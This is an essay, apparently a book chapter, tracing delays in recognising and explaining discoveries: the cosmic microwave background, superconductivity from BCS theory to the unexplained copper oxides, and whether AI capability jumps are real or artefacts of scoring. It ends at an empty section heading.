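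| 1959 | DeGrasse and colleagues, Bell Labs | 5.3 cm | about 3 K too warm | Noise in the antenna and amplifier |
| 1961 | Ohm, Bell Labs | 12.5 cm | 3.3 K too warm | Within the error |
| 1964 | Doroshkevich and Novikov, USSR | (theory) | near 0 K | A misreading of Ohm |
| 1964–65 | Penzias and Wilson, Bell Labs | 7.35 cm | 3.5 ± 1.0 K | A fault in the antenna, at first |

The radio results before 1964 came from different instruments at different wavelengths, yet all were off by about the same amount in the same direction. Each could be attributed to error on its own, but comparing them would have given researchers a reason to investigate further.

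The two Bell Labs teams dealt with their excess noise differently. Wilson, in *Two astronomical discoveries*, recalls that the 1959 group distributed it among the components until the total matched their measurement. They attributed 2 K to radiation from the ground, though they had expected less than 0.1 K, and attributed more noise to the amplifier than its makers thought it produced. Ed Ohm's components added up to 18.9 K, but he measured 22.2 K, and he published both numbers.

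In the Soviet Union, politics may have kept Tigran Shmaonov's measurement from being connected to Gamow's theory. Shmaonov made the measurement at the Pulkovo observatory as a doctoral student. His supervisor, Semyon Khaikin, told him that he couldn't explain the result, but that it might be important and Shmaonov should publish it. Zakharov (2025), in *Nearly forgotten results in development of physical cosmology*, argues that Khaikin probably knew of Gamow's theory and kept quiet. Gamow had failed to return from an official trip abroad, Soviet ideologists condemned the expanding universe as religious, and Khaikin had already lost his Moscow posts after colleagues accused him of "idealism". Zakharov's evidence that Khaikin knew of the theory is circumstantial, but the circumstances would explain why he kept quiet.

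### The meetings that went wrong

At least twice before 1965, someone compared the theory with data and drew the wrong conclusion.

The first occasion was in 1950, when the British astronomer Fred Hoyle reviewed a book that Gamow had co-written. Hoyle favoured the steady-state theory, in which the universe has no beginning and new matter forms continually as it expands. He objected that Gamow's model would leave space much hotter than McKellar's reading allowed. Hoyle was right to compare the two temperatures, since cyanogen cannot be colder than the radiation around it. But Gamow's figures at the time implied about 8 K, and the calculation was far too rough for a gap of a few degrees to refute the model.

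The second came in 1964, a year after Soviet authorities had lifted their unofficial ban on discussing the expanding universe. Andrei Doroshkevich and Igor Novikov published a paper that, according to *History and Problems of the Standard Model in Cosmology* (2023), was the first in print to recognize that the radiation could be detected as microwaves. Europhysics News (1979) reported that they also identified the right antenna, the Bell Labs horn that Ohm had used. They read Ohm's paper but misunderstood it. Ohm had 3.3 K left over after subtracting the noise of the atmosphere. Doroshkevich and Novikov mistook this remainder for the atmosphere's contribution, which is nearly the same amount, and concluded that the background was close to zero.

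Alpher and Herman had also privately asked radio astronomers and experimental physicists about detecting the radiation, and were told that nobody could measure anything so faint. By the mid-1950s Gamow's theory was also losing ground, because it could not explain the heavier elements and Hoyle's group had shown how stars could make them. Most astronomers seem to have dropped the whole theory, including the hot beginning, which does not depend on where carbon and iron come from.

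### How Penzias and Wilson ruled out everything else

Bell Labs built the horn antenna, with its 20-foot opening, in New Jersey in 1960 to catch signals bounced off a balloon satellite. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson took it over in 1963 for radio astronomy. Radio engineers express noise as the temperature of a resistor that would produce the same power. Everything warm adds noise, including the air, the ground and the antenna's own metal.

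Radio astronomers usually remove local noise by pointing at a source, then at the sky next to it, and subtracting. This also removes any radiation that is the same in every direction. Penzias and Wilson could not use this method because they were looking for a faint halo around the Milky Way, and an antenna inside the galaxy cannot point away from it. Penzias therefore built a reference source cooled with liquid helium, and they compared the antenna with that. They started at 7.35 centimetres, where they expected no detectable halo, so finding none would show that the method worked before they tried a longer wavelength.

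Penzias and Wilson expected 3.3 K of noise from the air and the antenna together but measured about 7.5 K. In his Nobel lecture, *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation* (1978), Wilson went through the possible causes of the excess.

The reference source, though the obvious candidate, could not explain the extra noise. It could not be colder than liquid helium, at 4.2 K, and the antenna was at least 2 K warmer than that. The noise had to come from the antenna or from beyond it.

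Some radio astronomers believed that the atmosphere gave off twice as much microwave noise as Penzias and Wilson had assumed. The pair tested this by tilting the horn from straight up towards the horizon, so that it looked through more air. The noise rose as it would if the air overhead contributed 2.3 K. They also pointed the horn at New York City and found nothing to explain the excess noise. The Milky Way should have added only about 0.02 K in the emptier parts of the sky, judging by its brightness at longer wavelengths. The same reasoning ruled out many separate radio sources as the cause.

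The remaining possible source was the horn's metal. After checking similar copper parts in the laboratory, Penzias and Wilson calculated that the horn's electrical resistance and radiation from the ground should together add 0.9 K. A pair of pigeons had roosted in the horn and coated part of it with droppings. Penzias and Wilson removed the birds, cleaned the horn, took its narrow end apart and put aluminium tape over the riveted joints, but the noise fell only slightly.

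Penzias and Wilson ruled out two more possibilities because the noise stayed the same over most of a year. The signal from any source in the solar system should have changed as the Earth moved. A nuclear test high above the Pacific in 1962 had filled the radiation belts around the Earth with charged particles, but any noise from these should have fallen as they thinned out. Just before publishing, Penzias and Wilson carried a transmitter round the hill to see how much radiation the horn picked up from the ground, and found less than 0.1 K.

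Penzias and Wilson (1965), in *A Measurement of Excess Antenna Temperature at 4080 Mc/s*, measured a total antenna temperature of 6.7 K. They attributed 2.3 K to the atmosphere and 0.9 K to the antenna and ground, which left 3.5 K unexplained. Their error estimate of 1.0 K was deliberately generous, because they added up the largest likely error from each source.

### A phone call about something else

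At Princeton, also in New Jersey, the physicist Robert Dicke had predicted the same radiation by a third line of reasoning. He suspected that the universe expands and contracts in cycles. Each contraction would have to heat the universe above ten billion kelvin to break the old heavy elements back down into hydrogen for new stars. His colleague James Peebles calculated that the leftover radiation should now be at 10 K or more, and Peter Roll and David Wilkinson were building a receiver to find it.

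According to *Historical Aspects of Post-1850 Cosmology* (2014), the group did not know in early 1965 that Alpher and Herman had made a prediction. Dicke had once heard Gamow lecture but said he had forgotten it, and Gamow did not believe him. Dicke had also published an upper limit of 20 K on such radiation in 1946, in the paper that introduced the tilting test.

Peebles had described his calculation in a talk at Johns Hopkins University. Ken Turner, a radio astronomer, told his friend Bernard Burke about it. Later, Penzias was on the phone with Burke about another matter, and Burke happened to ask how the halo experiment was going. Penzias complained about the noise, and Burke suggested that he contact Princeton. Dicke was having lunch with his team when Penzias rang. After hanging up he told them, "Well boys, we've been scooped."

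The Princeton group visited, checked the equipment and agreed that the measurement was probably right. The two teams then sent separate letters to the *Astrophysical Journal*, dated 7 and 13 May 1965. *Cosmic Black-Body Radiation* (Dicke, Peebles and colleagues, 1965) explained the radiation. It cited Gamow's group for work on the formation of elements but not for predicting the radiation, which caused lasting resentment. Penzias and Wilson mentioned the Princeton account in one sentence, as a possible explanation. Wilson liked the steady-state theory and thought the measurement might outlast the cosmology. He realised that other people took the cosmology seriously on 21 May, when his father brought back a copy of the *New York Times* with the horn on its front page.

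### Twenty-four years, seventeen or one

Counted from three starting points to three standards of proof, the delay in years was:

| Start of the count | Explanation proposed (1965) | Agreement at several wavelengths (1966) | Full spectrum measured (1990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKellar's reading (1941) | 24 | 25 | 49 |
| Alpher and Herman's prediction (1948) | 17 | 18 | 42 |
| Penzias and Wilson's first measurements (1964) | 1 | 2 | 26 |

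If the recognition lag is counted from the first recorded observation, as with fission, it starts in 1941 with McKellar's record. Ćirković and Perović reject claims of earlier detection because nobody credits Galileo with discovering Neptune, although he saw it in 1612. That is a fair rule for giving credit, but it doesn't change when the lag starts. The 1948 row instead measures the time from the prediction to its test. Better communication could have saved at most that much time, since there was no prediction to pass on before 1948.

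Of the 25 years from 1941 to 1966, about 24 passed before the radiation was recognised. An explanation already existed when Penzias and Wilson ran out of ordinary causes to check. It predicted that the radiation would have a black-body spectrum, which at 3 K means a definite brightness at every wavelength. Measurements soon supported this. Roll and Wilkinson measured 3.0 ± 0.5 K at 3.2 centimetres in December 1965, and other groups got similar values at about 21 centimetres. Three groups independently realised that McKellar's cyanogen results were due to the same radiation. *The black-body universe*, published in Physics Today in September 1966, reported the new results as further evidence for a primeval fireball.

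Rival explanations remained viable because nearly all the early measurements were at long wavelengths. At those wavelengths, a dense body at 3 K looks the same as a thin cloud at 30 K that emits a tenth as much radiation as a black body would. The two differ clearly only at wavelengths of about a millimetre or less, where the Earth's atmosphere interferes with measurements.

Hoyle and Chandra Wickramasinghe used this freedom to propose that the radiation was ordinary starlight, which dust had absorbed and given off again as heat. Ordinary dust is too sparse and does not glow like a black body, so they suggested graphite needles. Hoyle's camp later proposed iron whiskers, which absorb microwaves far more effectively. Other astronomers proposed a vast number of faint separate sources, but the radiation turned out to be so smooth across the sky that they would have needed far more sources than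 there are known galaxies. Some of the alternatives came from people who accepted the Big Bang and doubted only that the radiation dated from its earliest stages.

By 1978 balloon measurements had followed the spectrum past its peak, and Wilson already thought the spectrum would be very hard to imitate. In 1990 scientists using the American satellite COBE showed that it matched a black body almost perfectly. Ćirković and Perović date wide agreement from COBE and describe the earlier agreement as moderate. That seems a little strict, since Wilson remembers few astronomers challenging him, but 1990 is a reasonable date for when the alternatives became very hard to defend. Hoyle and two colleagues still published a new version of their alternative in 1993.

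### Little to decide, and much to pass on

Nobody could build a weapon from the background radiation or get hurt by it, so institutions had little to decide. Their response consisted mostly of the two laboratories agreeing, within weeks, to publish together. In 1966 Wilson's director at Bell Labs told him and Penzias to preserve the first chart that showed the radiation, and reminded them that they owed the telephone company half their time.

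The phone call probably saved only months. Roll and Wilkinson finished their own measurement that December, after an interruption to visit Bell Labs, and would very likely have found the radiation without help. The longer delay came earlier, when the relevant results were already in print but had not been connected. *The Cosmic Microwave Background*, a review of the field, notes that Alpher and Herman's prediction had little impact and contained no suggestion that existing technology could test it. A radio engineer who read the prediction would have learned a temperature, but not which wavelength to use or how much extra noise to expect. Doroshkevich and Novikov connected the prediction to radio measurements sixteen years after it was made.

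People with data can help by reporting a discrepancy where others can find it. The 1959 team at Bell Labs attributed its surplus to known sources of noise. Ohm published his, and two theorists in Moscow who knew exactly what they were looking for found the paper. But they needed someone to tell them what one number in it meant. Burke gave Penzias roughly that kind of help a year later.

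## Superconductivity, with and without a theory

When Penzias and Wilson ran out of ordinary causes for their noise, a theory that explained it already existed. The physicists who discovered superconductivity had no such theory. They saw at once that it was new, but explaining it in metals took 46 years. Physicists still have no accepted explanation for superconductivity in copper-oxide ceramics, which was discovered forty years ago.

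### Forty-six years to a theory

In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury with liquid helium and found that its electrical resistance vanished at about 4.2 K. *Einstein and the Early Theory of Superconductivity, 1919-1922* notes that the theories of the time made no definite prediction about resistance at such low temperatures. According to Schmalian (2010), in *Failed theories of superconductivity*, Onnes was probably investigating this range partly because Lord Kelvin had mistakenly argued that the resistance of every substance would become infinite near absolute zero.

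For the first fifteen years nobody could have explained superconductivity, because it depends on quantum mechanics, which physicists worked out only in 1925 and 1926. In 1922 Einstein proposed that the current runs along closed chains of molecules. He suggested testing this by checking whether a superconducting current could cross between two different metals, which could not share a chain. Onnes sent such a current from lead to tin, contradicting the proposal, and Einstein reported the result in a postscript to his paper.

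Quantum mechanics soon explained magnetism and ordinary conduction, but explaining superconductivity took another 31 years. Niels Bohr withdrew his theory of superconductivity at the page-proof stage after Felix Bloch criticised it. Bloch had also disproved a theory of his own, and colleagues liked to quote his joking theorem that every theory of superconductivity can be disproved.

Theorists were working partly from a wrong description. Most thought of a superconductor as a perfect conductor, which would trap any magnetic field present when it was cooled. In 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld found that a superconductor pushes the field out, whether the field was applied before or after cooling. The brothers Fritz and Heinz London soon described this with an equation, and Vitaly Ginzburg and Lev Landau published a fuller description in 1950. Physicists still use both, although neither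 explains what the electrons are doing. Werner Heisenberg still treated perfect conduction as the basic fact after the Second World War, and his theory failed.

John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published the accepted explanation, now called BCS theory, in 1957. Electrons repel each other, but an electron moving through a metal also attracts the positively charged atoms around it. The atoms are heavy and respond slowly, so they are still bunched together after the electron has gone, and their concentrated positive charge attracts a second electron. At low temperatures, this weak attraction binds electrons into pairs, and all the pairs share one quantum state. An obstacle could slow the current only by breaking pairs, which takes more energy than is available at those temperatures.

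The recognition lag was thus close to zero and the explanation lag 46 years.

### The supposed limit of 30 kelvin

In its simplest form, BCS theory gives the temperature Tc below which a metal superconducts as

Tc ≈ 1.13 × θ × e^(−1/λ)

where θ is a typical frequency of the atoms' vibrations, expressed as a temperature, and λ is the strength of the attraction. If θ is 300 K and λ is 0.3, Tc is about 12 K. The formula holds only for weak attraction, but nothing in it stops at 30 K. Yet by 1986, as Sadovskii (2025) recalls in *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors*, most physicists believed that atomic vibrations (phonons) could not produce superconductivity above 30 to 40 K.

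Part of this belief came from experience with real metals. William McMillan had extended BCS theory to stronger attraction and predicted a maximum of 30 to 40 K. *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons* traces that number to the particular materials he had studied. A stronger attraction helps electrons to pair, but it also makes the atoms vibrate more slowly, which lowers Tc. In the simple model that Sadovskii reviews, the two effects together leave a maximum of

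highest Tc ≈ 0.13 × θ₀

where θ₀ is the frequency the atoms would have without the electrons' influence. A θ₀ of 250 K gives about 32 K. Light, tightly bound atoms such as hydrogen vibrate much faster, and a θ₀ of 1,500 K gives nearly 200 K. *Understanding Novel Superconductors with Ab Initio Calculations* (2019) makes the same point with figures for the best superconductors known around 1970, which give a maximum of about 25 K.

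The belief also drew on a 1972 paper by Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson. They argued that the attraction through the atoms could never exceed the electrons' own repulsion, because the crystal would become unstable. Pairing would then be possible only because the atoms respond slowly, which lets the two electrons of a pair keep out of each other's way. In a modern version of the argument, the best achievable temperature is

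Tc ≈ E × e^(−4 − 3/λ)

where E is the energy scale of the repulsion, again as a temperature. With E at 60,000 K (about 5 electronvolts) and λ at 0.8, this comes to 26 K.

Cohen and Anderson's algebra is right, but their assumption about stability is wrong. *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2007), a memoir by Ginzburg's former student Sadovskii, explains that David Kirzhnits and his colleagues in Moscow found the correct condition, which allows the attraction to be stronger than the repulsion. They also showed that many ordinary materials break Cohen and Anderson's rule. Kirzhnits and two colleagues had examined essentially the same argument two years before Cohen and Anderson, but no English translation was available. Cohen later accepted the criticism, but according to Sadovskii, Anderson never did.

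BCS theory therefore did not imply a limit of 30 K. Mikhail Eremets's group confirmed this experimentally in 2015 with a compound of hydrogen and sulphur that superconducts at about 200 K under more than a million atmospheres. Sadovskii writes that nobody doubted that phonons were responsible. At ordinary pressure, though, 30 K has remained a good rule of thumb. *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure* (2025) gives the record for a phonon superconductor at that pressure as 39 K, in magnesium diboride. From calculations for more than 20,000 metals, it concludes that no strict law keeps the transition temperature low, but that reaching room temperature this way is extremely unlikely.

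### From 30 to 90 kelvin in a year

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, searched for superconductors among oxides, ceramics that mostly conduct badly or not at all. They were looking for an especially strong interaction between electrons and atoms, though most theorists now doubt that this interaction is the main cause of the superconductivity they found. In 1986 they reported that a compound of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen began to superconduct at around 30 K. The previous record was 23 K, so, as Grace (2020) observes in *Discontinuous progress in history*, the result was surprising more for theory than for the temperature.

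Other laboratories confirmed it by the end of the year. Early in 1987 Paul Chu in Houston and Maw-Kuen Wu in Alabama, working together, replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and raised the transition temperature above 90 K. Groups in China and Japan found similar compounds at almost the same time. These materials could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K and is far cheaper than liquid helium. By 1988 other copper oxides had reached about 125 K.

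In March 1987 thousands of physicists packed a New York hotel to hear the latest results. The session ran until the early hours and became known as the Woodstock of physics. The Soviet Academy of Sciences held a similar session in Moscow, with television monitors in the street. Bednorz and Müller received the Nobel Prize in Physics that autumn. It came sooner after the discovery than any earlier physics prize, and it was a rare award for an effect that nobody could explain.

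The Soviet physicist Aleksandr Rusakov may have seen the effect more than ten years earlier. Around 1974, while visiting the United States, he worked with Chu and Theodore Geballe on copper chloride under pressure. The resistance dropped suddenly at temperatures up to 90 K, and the samples showed traces of the magnetic behaviour of a superconductor. Rusakov believed the samples were superconducting, but his senior colleagues did not, and their first paper did not call them superconducting. Back in Moscow he published the claim and received lavish funding. But the effect became harder to find as the samples improved, and interest faded. Ginzburg's former student now thinks the poorer samples contained a little copper oxide as an impurity.

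If he is right, superconductivity in the copper oxides had a recognition lag of about twelve years. Nobody has confirmed his claim. Physicists probably lost interest mainly because they could not reproduce the result, which would have been a good reason to doubt it at any temperature. The supposed limit made it easier to disbelieve the evidence while it was still new.

Ginzburg never accepted the limit. He proposed ways around it from 1964 onward, and in the 1970s he obtained Soviet funding for a group to look for high-temperature superconductors. Yet he and Anderson dismissed the idea that repulsion could pair electrons, because impurities would break up the unusual pairs that result. That objection applies to large pairs, but the pairs in a material with a high Tc are small, so moderately pure samples are good enough.

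### Competing explanations of the copper oxides

All the high-temperature copper oxides contain flat layers of copper and oxygen. In the undoped compound, these layers are insulating and each copper atom's magnetic moment points the opposite way to its neighbours'. Chemists alter the composition to remove some electrons, leaving "holes" that can carry current. The magnetic order disappears, and at around 0.2 holes per copper atom the material superconducts. At lower hole densities, a "pseudogap" opens well above Tc, meaning that electrons can no longer have some of the energies they normally could.

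The electrons form pairs, as they do in metals, but the pairs have a different shape. In these "d-wave" pairs, the two electrons mostly avoid being on the same atom. *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors* (Bathinda, 2026) describes three main schools of thought about what holds the pairs together.

| Proposed cause of pairing | What it helps to explain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic fluctuations, in the role that phonons play in metals | Why superconductivity appears where magnetism weakens | The electrons that pair also produce the fluctuations |
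| Repulsion between electrons alone | The d-wave shape | The clear derivation needs much weaker repulsion than copper oxides have |
| Superexchange, which draws electrons with opposite magnetic moments to neighbouring copper atoms | Why pairing is so strong | It is hard to extend to similar superconductors without copper |

Anthony Leggett pointed out a problem with magnetic fluctuations as an explanation for electron pairing. In a metal, the atoms keep vibrating however many electrons have paired. Magnetic fluctuations come from the electrons themselves, so they should weaken as more electrons pair, and it isn't clear what would then hold the pairs together. Anderson added that the magnetic interactions are too fast to act like the slow response of atoms in BCS theory.

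Landau had seen how repulsion might bind particles together. The overall force can be repulsive as long as it is attractive for one particular kind of relative motion. Two electrons that circle each other at a distance avoid the strongest repulsion. Theorists can derive such pairs step by step when the repulsion is weak, but they have no equally clear explanation for pairing under the strong repulsion in copper oxides.

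Anderson favoured superexchange, and in 2022 Shane O'Mahony and colleagues tested it in a copper oxide containing bismuth, where the height of certain oxygen atoms above the copper rises and falls every 2.6 nanometres. This height affects how much energy it takes to move an electron between copper and oxygen, and superexchange should weaken as that energy increases. The team used a scanning tunnelling microscope to measure both the energy and the density of electron pairs across the crystal. There were fewer pairs where the energy was higher, and the rate of decrease agreed reasonably well with an independent calculation. This is good evidence that the energy affects pairing, but the link from the calculation to superexchange is less direct. Bathinda leaves open whether other specialists will accept the result as the solution.

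There is also a pattern that neither repulsion nor superexchange yet accounts for. In samples with many holes, the resistivity above Tc follows

resistivity = A × T + B × T²

Louis Taillefer and colleagues found that Tc rises in proportion to A, and that both fall to zero at the same hole density. Whatever scatters the electrons above Tc therefore seems connected to whatever pairs them below it. Iron-based and organic superconductors show the same pattern. Bathinda would consider the problem solved once someone derives this relation from a theory that also explains why superconductivity is most robust near 0.19 holes per copper atom.

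Work published in the second half of 2026 has not settled the question. In July, *Cooper Pairing Mediated by Onsite Exchange* (2026) said that physicists had reached no consensus since 1986 and proposed another mechanism. *Chemical Perspectives on Cuprate Superconductivity* (2026) did the same in August. In October, *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* (McRae, 2026) reported evidence that the pseudogap competes with superconductivity and may not help to produce it. SciTechDaily (2026) described work from the University of Warwick suggesting that the crystal structure of these materials may hold superconductivity back. A review published on 1 December, *A layer-number perspective on high-temperature superconductivity in the BSCCO family* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), confirmed that Tc in the bismuth compounds rises as the number of copper-oxygen layers increases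 from one to three, but found that several causes may be acting together.

Artificial intelligence has so far helped more with finding superconducting materials than with explaining them. ECOticias (2026) reported in July that AI had helped scientists discover two new superconductors, but the copper oxides remain unexplained. The lag between their discovery and an explanation is therefore censored, at least 40 years long and still growing.

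### What officials promised and what engineers built

Governments acted before there was a theory. Within months of the discoveries, US agencies moved about $45 million from other research to the new materials. A White House briefing paper of May 1987, *Superconductivity*, suggested that their economic impact could match or exceed the transistor's. On 28 July President Reagan spoke about their commercial uses at a Washington conference that the organisers had closed to foreigners other than journalists. He mentioned predictions of levitating trains, supercomputers on a single chip and cheaper medical scanners, and said the breakthroughs had "outrun existing theories", which he treated as a sign of opportunity (Reagan Library, 1987).

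Reagan announced an eleven-point plan, which the White House set out in *The President's Superconductivity Initiative* (1987). It included research centres, quick grants for turning the ceramics into wires and films, faster patent processing, and nearly $150 million over three years for military work. Reagan also asked Congress to relax antitrust law and to let government laboratories withhold commercially valuable results from freedom of information requests. The reason for this secrecy was competition with other countries, above all Japan, whereas Szilard had wanted secrecy in 1939 because fission might be dangerous.

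The National Superconductivity and Competitiveness Act of 1988 (Public Law 100-697), which became law that November, called for a five-year national plan with goals and a role for each agency. The White House science office had nine months to deliver the plan and then had to report on progress every year.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, reviewed the results in its 1990 report *High-Temperature Superconductivity in Perspective*. OTA called the federal response substantial and timely. Federal spending on the new materials had grown to about $130 million a year, more than any other government spent. But coordination between agencies was still weak, and Congress had had limited success in improving it. OTA was more worried about industry. In 1988 Japanese companies had invested about $107 million in the new materials and American companies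 about $73 million, even though the Japanese companies expected their first products around 2000 and the American companies expected theirs in 1992.

OTA also stated that there was no theory of the new materials, but it still made useful forecasts, based largely on the history of the older superconductors. Onnes had discovered superconductivity in 1911, but practical materials arrived only in the 1960s. By 1989 the biggest commercial use was in magnets for medical scanners, a use few people had foreseen even ten years before. OTA expected wide use of the copper oxides to take 10 to 20 years. Its forecasts for particular uses compare with later events as follows.

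| Use of copper oxides | OTA's forecast in 1990 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic sensors and simple microwave devices | Realistic within 5 years | Companies sold small numbers in the 1990s |
| Medical equipment | Possible in 10 to 15 years | Scanners still rely mainly on the older metals |
| Electric power | More than 15 years, if feasible at all | A 600-metre cable joined Long Island's grid in 2008 |
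| High-field magnets | Older metals the only realistic option for the foreseeable future | An American team ran a large 20-tesla magnet in 2021 |

These forecasts were much more accurate than the hopes of 1987, but even 10 to 20 years was too optimistic for wide use. According to *Commercial Applications*, a page by the industry group CCAS, the major commercial uses in medicine, science and industry all rely on the older, low-temperature materials.

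Most of the delay had little to do with the missing theory. The copper oxides are brittle, and current flows poorly between misaligned crystal grains, so engineers spent years learning to grow aligned layers on metal tape. Some projects would have failed even with a perfect material. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a room-temperature superconductor would hardly improve the prospects for levitating trains in the United States, because land and track account for most of the cost.

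A theory would not necessarily have led engineers to the right materials either. *BCS theory of superconductivity* (2009), a polemic against the theory, reports that Bernd Matthias, who discovered many superconducting compounds, repeatedly complained that BCS theory could not predict which materials would superconduct. For the copper oxides, researchers could measure how much current, heat and magnetic field a sample would tolerate and design equipment within those limits.

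Researchers had much less basis for predicting the next record critical temperature (Tc). In 1987, after the maximum Tc had roughly tripled in a year, room-temperature superconductivity seemed imminent to many people. By 1990 the highest reproducible Tc was still 125 K, and the U.S. Office of Technology Assessment wrote that nobody knew whether anyone would find a material with a higher one.

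## Whether AI capabilities jump, and whether jumps can be forecast

AI developers can usually estimate a model's pretraining loss before they train it, so they know more about their next model than physicists in 1990 knew about the next record temperature for superconductivity. But they often cannot predict which tasks the model will be able to do, and some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly.

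### What counts as a jump

To claim that a capability has jumped, a researcher needs a scored task, a trend fitted to earlier results, and some idea of how far results normally stray from that trend. Suppose four successive models score 10, 14, 17 and 22 on a test. Extending the trend gives about 26 for the fifth. A score of 28 would be within normal variation, but 60 would be a jump.

People use the word for three different things.

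A threshold in model size appears when a developer trains a family of models that differ mainly in size, and only the large ones can do a task. Size usually means the number of weights, or parameters. Most of the debate about emergent capabilities concerns such thresholds.

A sudden change can also happen while a single model is training. The best-known example is grokking, which was found in earlier work that Hong and Hong (2025) review in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. Small networks learning modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) first memorise their training examples and do no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, they suddenly get the new ones right too. Hong and Hong looked for something similar in a model of 3.6 million parameters trained on Shakespeare. At one point in training, its output changed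 from fragments to proper words, but the loss curve showed no visible change, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed it. This result is weak evidence about large models because it comes from a single tiny one.

A trend break across releases is a lasting change in the rate of improvement from one finished model to the next. For example, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated from figures OpenAI published in November 2026 that pretraining loss had been falling faster since early that year. No single release has to stand out. If scores rise by 4 points per release and then start rising by 8, five releases later they are 20 points above the old trend.

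To get warning of all three, a developer would have to test smaller models from the same family, copies of one model saved throughout its training, and a long series of finished models.

### Smooth loss and surprising abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's loss on a broad range of text falls smoothly as models grow, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Google DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed under 30%, and the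 largest, with 280 billion, reached 60%.

Ganguli and colleagues compared a model's performance on a specific task to the weather on a single day, which is harder to predict than the average for a season. The model's loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, and very few of them involve three-digit sums, so a model can get much better at these sums without noticeably changing its loss.

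A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the phenomenon its usual definition: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above it. That size varies widely between tasks. Training a model to write out its intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at about 40 million parameters, while models needed 540 billion to beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Wei and colleagues also warned that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, since better training data can lower it.

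Results on the Word in Context benchmark had already misled people. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the cause was the model's basic design, which predicts text from left to right. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the old design, used about eight times as much computing power as GPT-3, and beat chance. Like the physicists who believed in a 30-kelvin limit on superconductivity, GPT-3's developers had reason to think that scaling up the same design would not work.

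The early graphs had few data points around the model sizes where performance appeared to jump. There was no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody can tell from that graph whether accuracy on addition rose suddenly or steadily across the thirteenfold gap.

### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if every token in it is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then for an answer of L tokens

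chance of an exact match ≈ p^L

The table shows what happens as p improves.

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens in 50 | Exact match, 50-token answer | Exact match, 5-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% | 59% |
| 0.92 | 4 | 1.5% | 66% |
| 0.94 | 3 | 4.5% | 73% |
| 0.96 | 2 | 13% | 82% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60% | 95% |

Raising accuracy per token from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts exact-match success on a 50-token answer from about 0.5% to about 60%. Nothing sudden happens to the model, which just makes fewer mistakes in each row. On the five-token answer, the same improvement looks gradual. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from a formula in which

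−log(chance of N correct tokens in a row) is proportional to N × S^(−α)

where S is the model's size and α is a positive constant. The larger N is, the steeper the rise.

Small tests make apparent jumps in capability look sharper. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of scoring exactly zero on 100 questions, so it looks as if it cannot do the task. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 family many more arithmetic problems, even the smaller models did better than chance. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement.

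They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, using a measure of suddenness from its creators:

suddenness = (highest score − lowest score) / typical step between neighbouring sizes

The typical step is based on the median, so one big step hardly affects it. Scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 60 have a typical step of 1 and a suddenness of 58, while a steady climb from 2 to 60 over the same five models has a suddenness of 4. By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring methods ever produced a possible jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand came from two scoring methods. One was exact match, and the other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the right option gets the highest probability, however narrowly, and none otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models on such multiple-choice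 tasks by the probability they gave the right option, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

This explains many of the early examples, probably most, but not all. Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring and called it an incomplete explanation at best, partly because some jumps occur in tasks that need only a single choice. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still found a threshold when they scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation among the tasks with sharp jumps even when partly correct answers earn credit. The formula for exact matches is also only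 approximate because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, a model's errors are not really independent.

A jump that results from how a task is scored can still matter a great deal, because people often need the whole answer to be right. A short program with one wrong token may not run. A programmer has no use for a model that writes a working program 0.5% of the time, but can use one that succeeds 60% of the time. Similarly, one mistake can ruin a cyberattack in which a model must carry out a long series of steps.

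A smooth underlying trend doesn't make the jump easy to forecast either. If a developer expects a per-token accuracy of 97%, give or take one percentage point, the forecast chance of getting every token right in a 50-token answer ranges from 13% to 36%. Wei and colleagues checked six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that loss on the correct answers was already improving in models that still scored near chance, but they could not tell from this when the scores would start to rise.

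### The same recipe, different results

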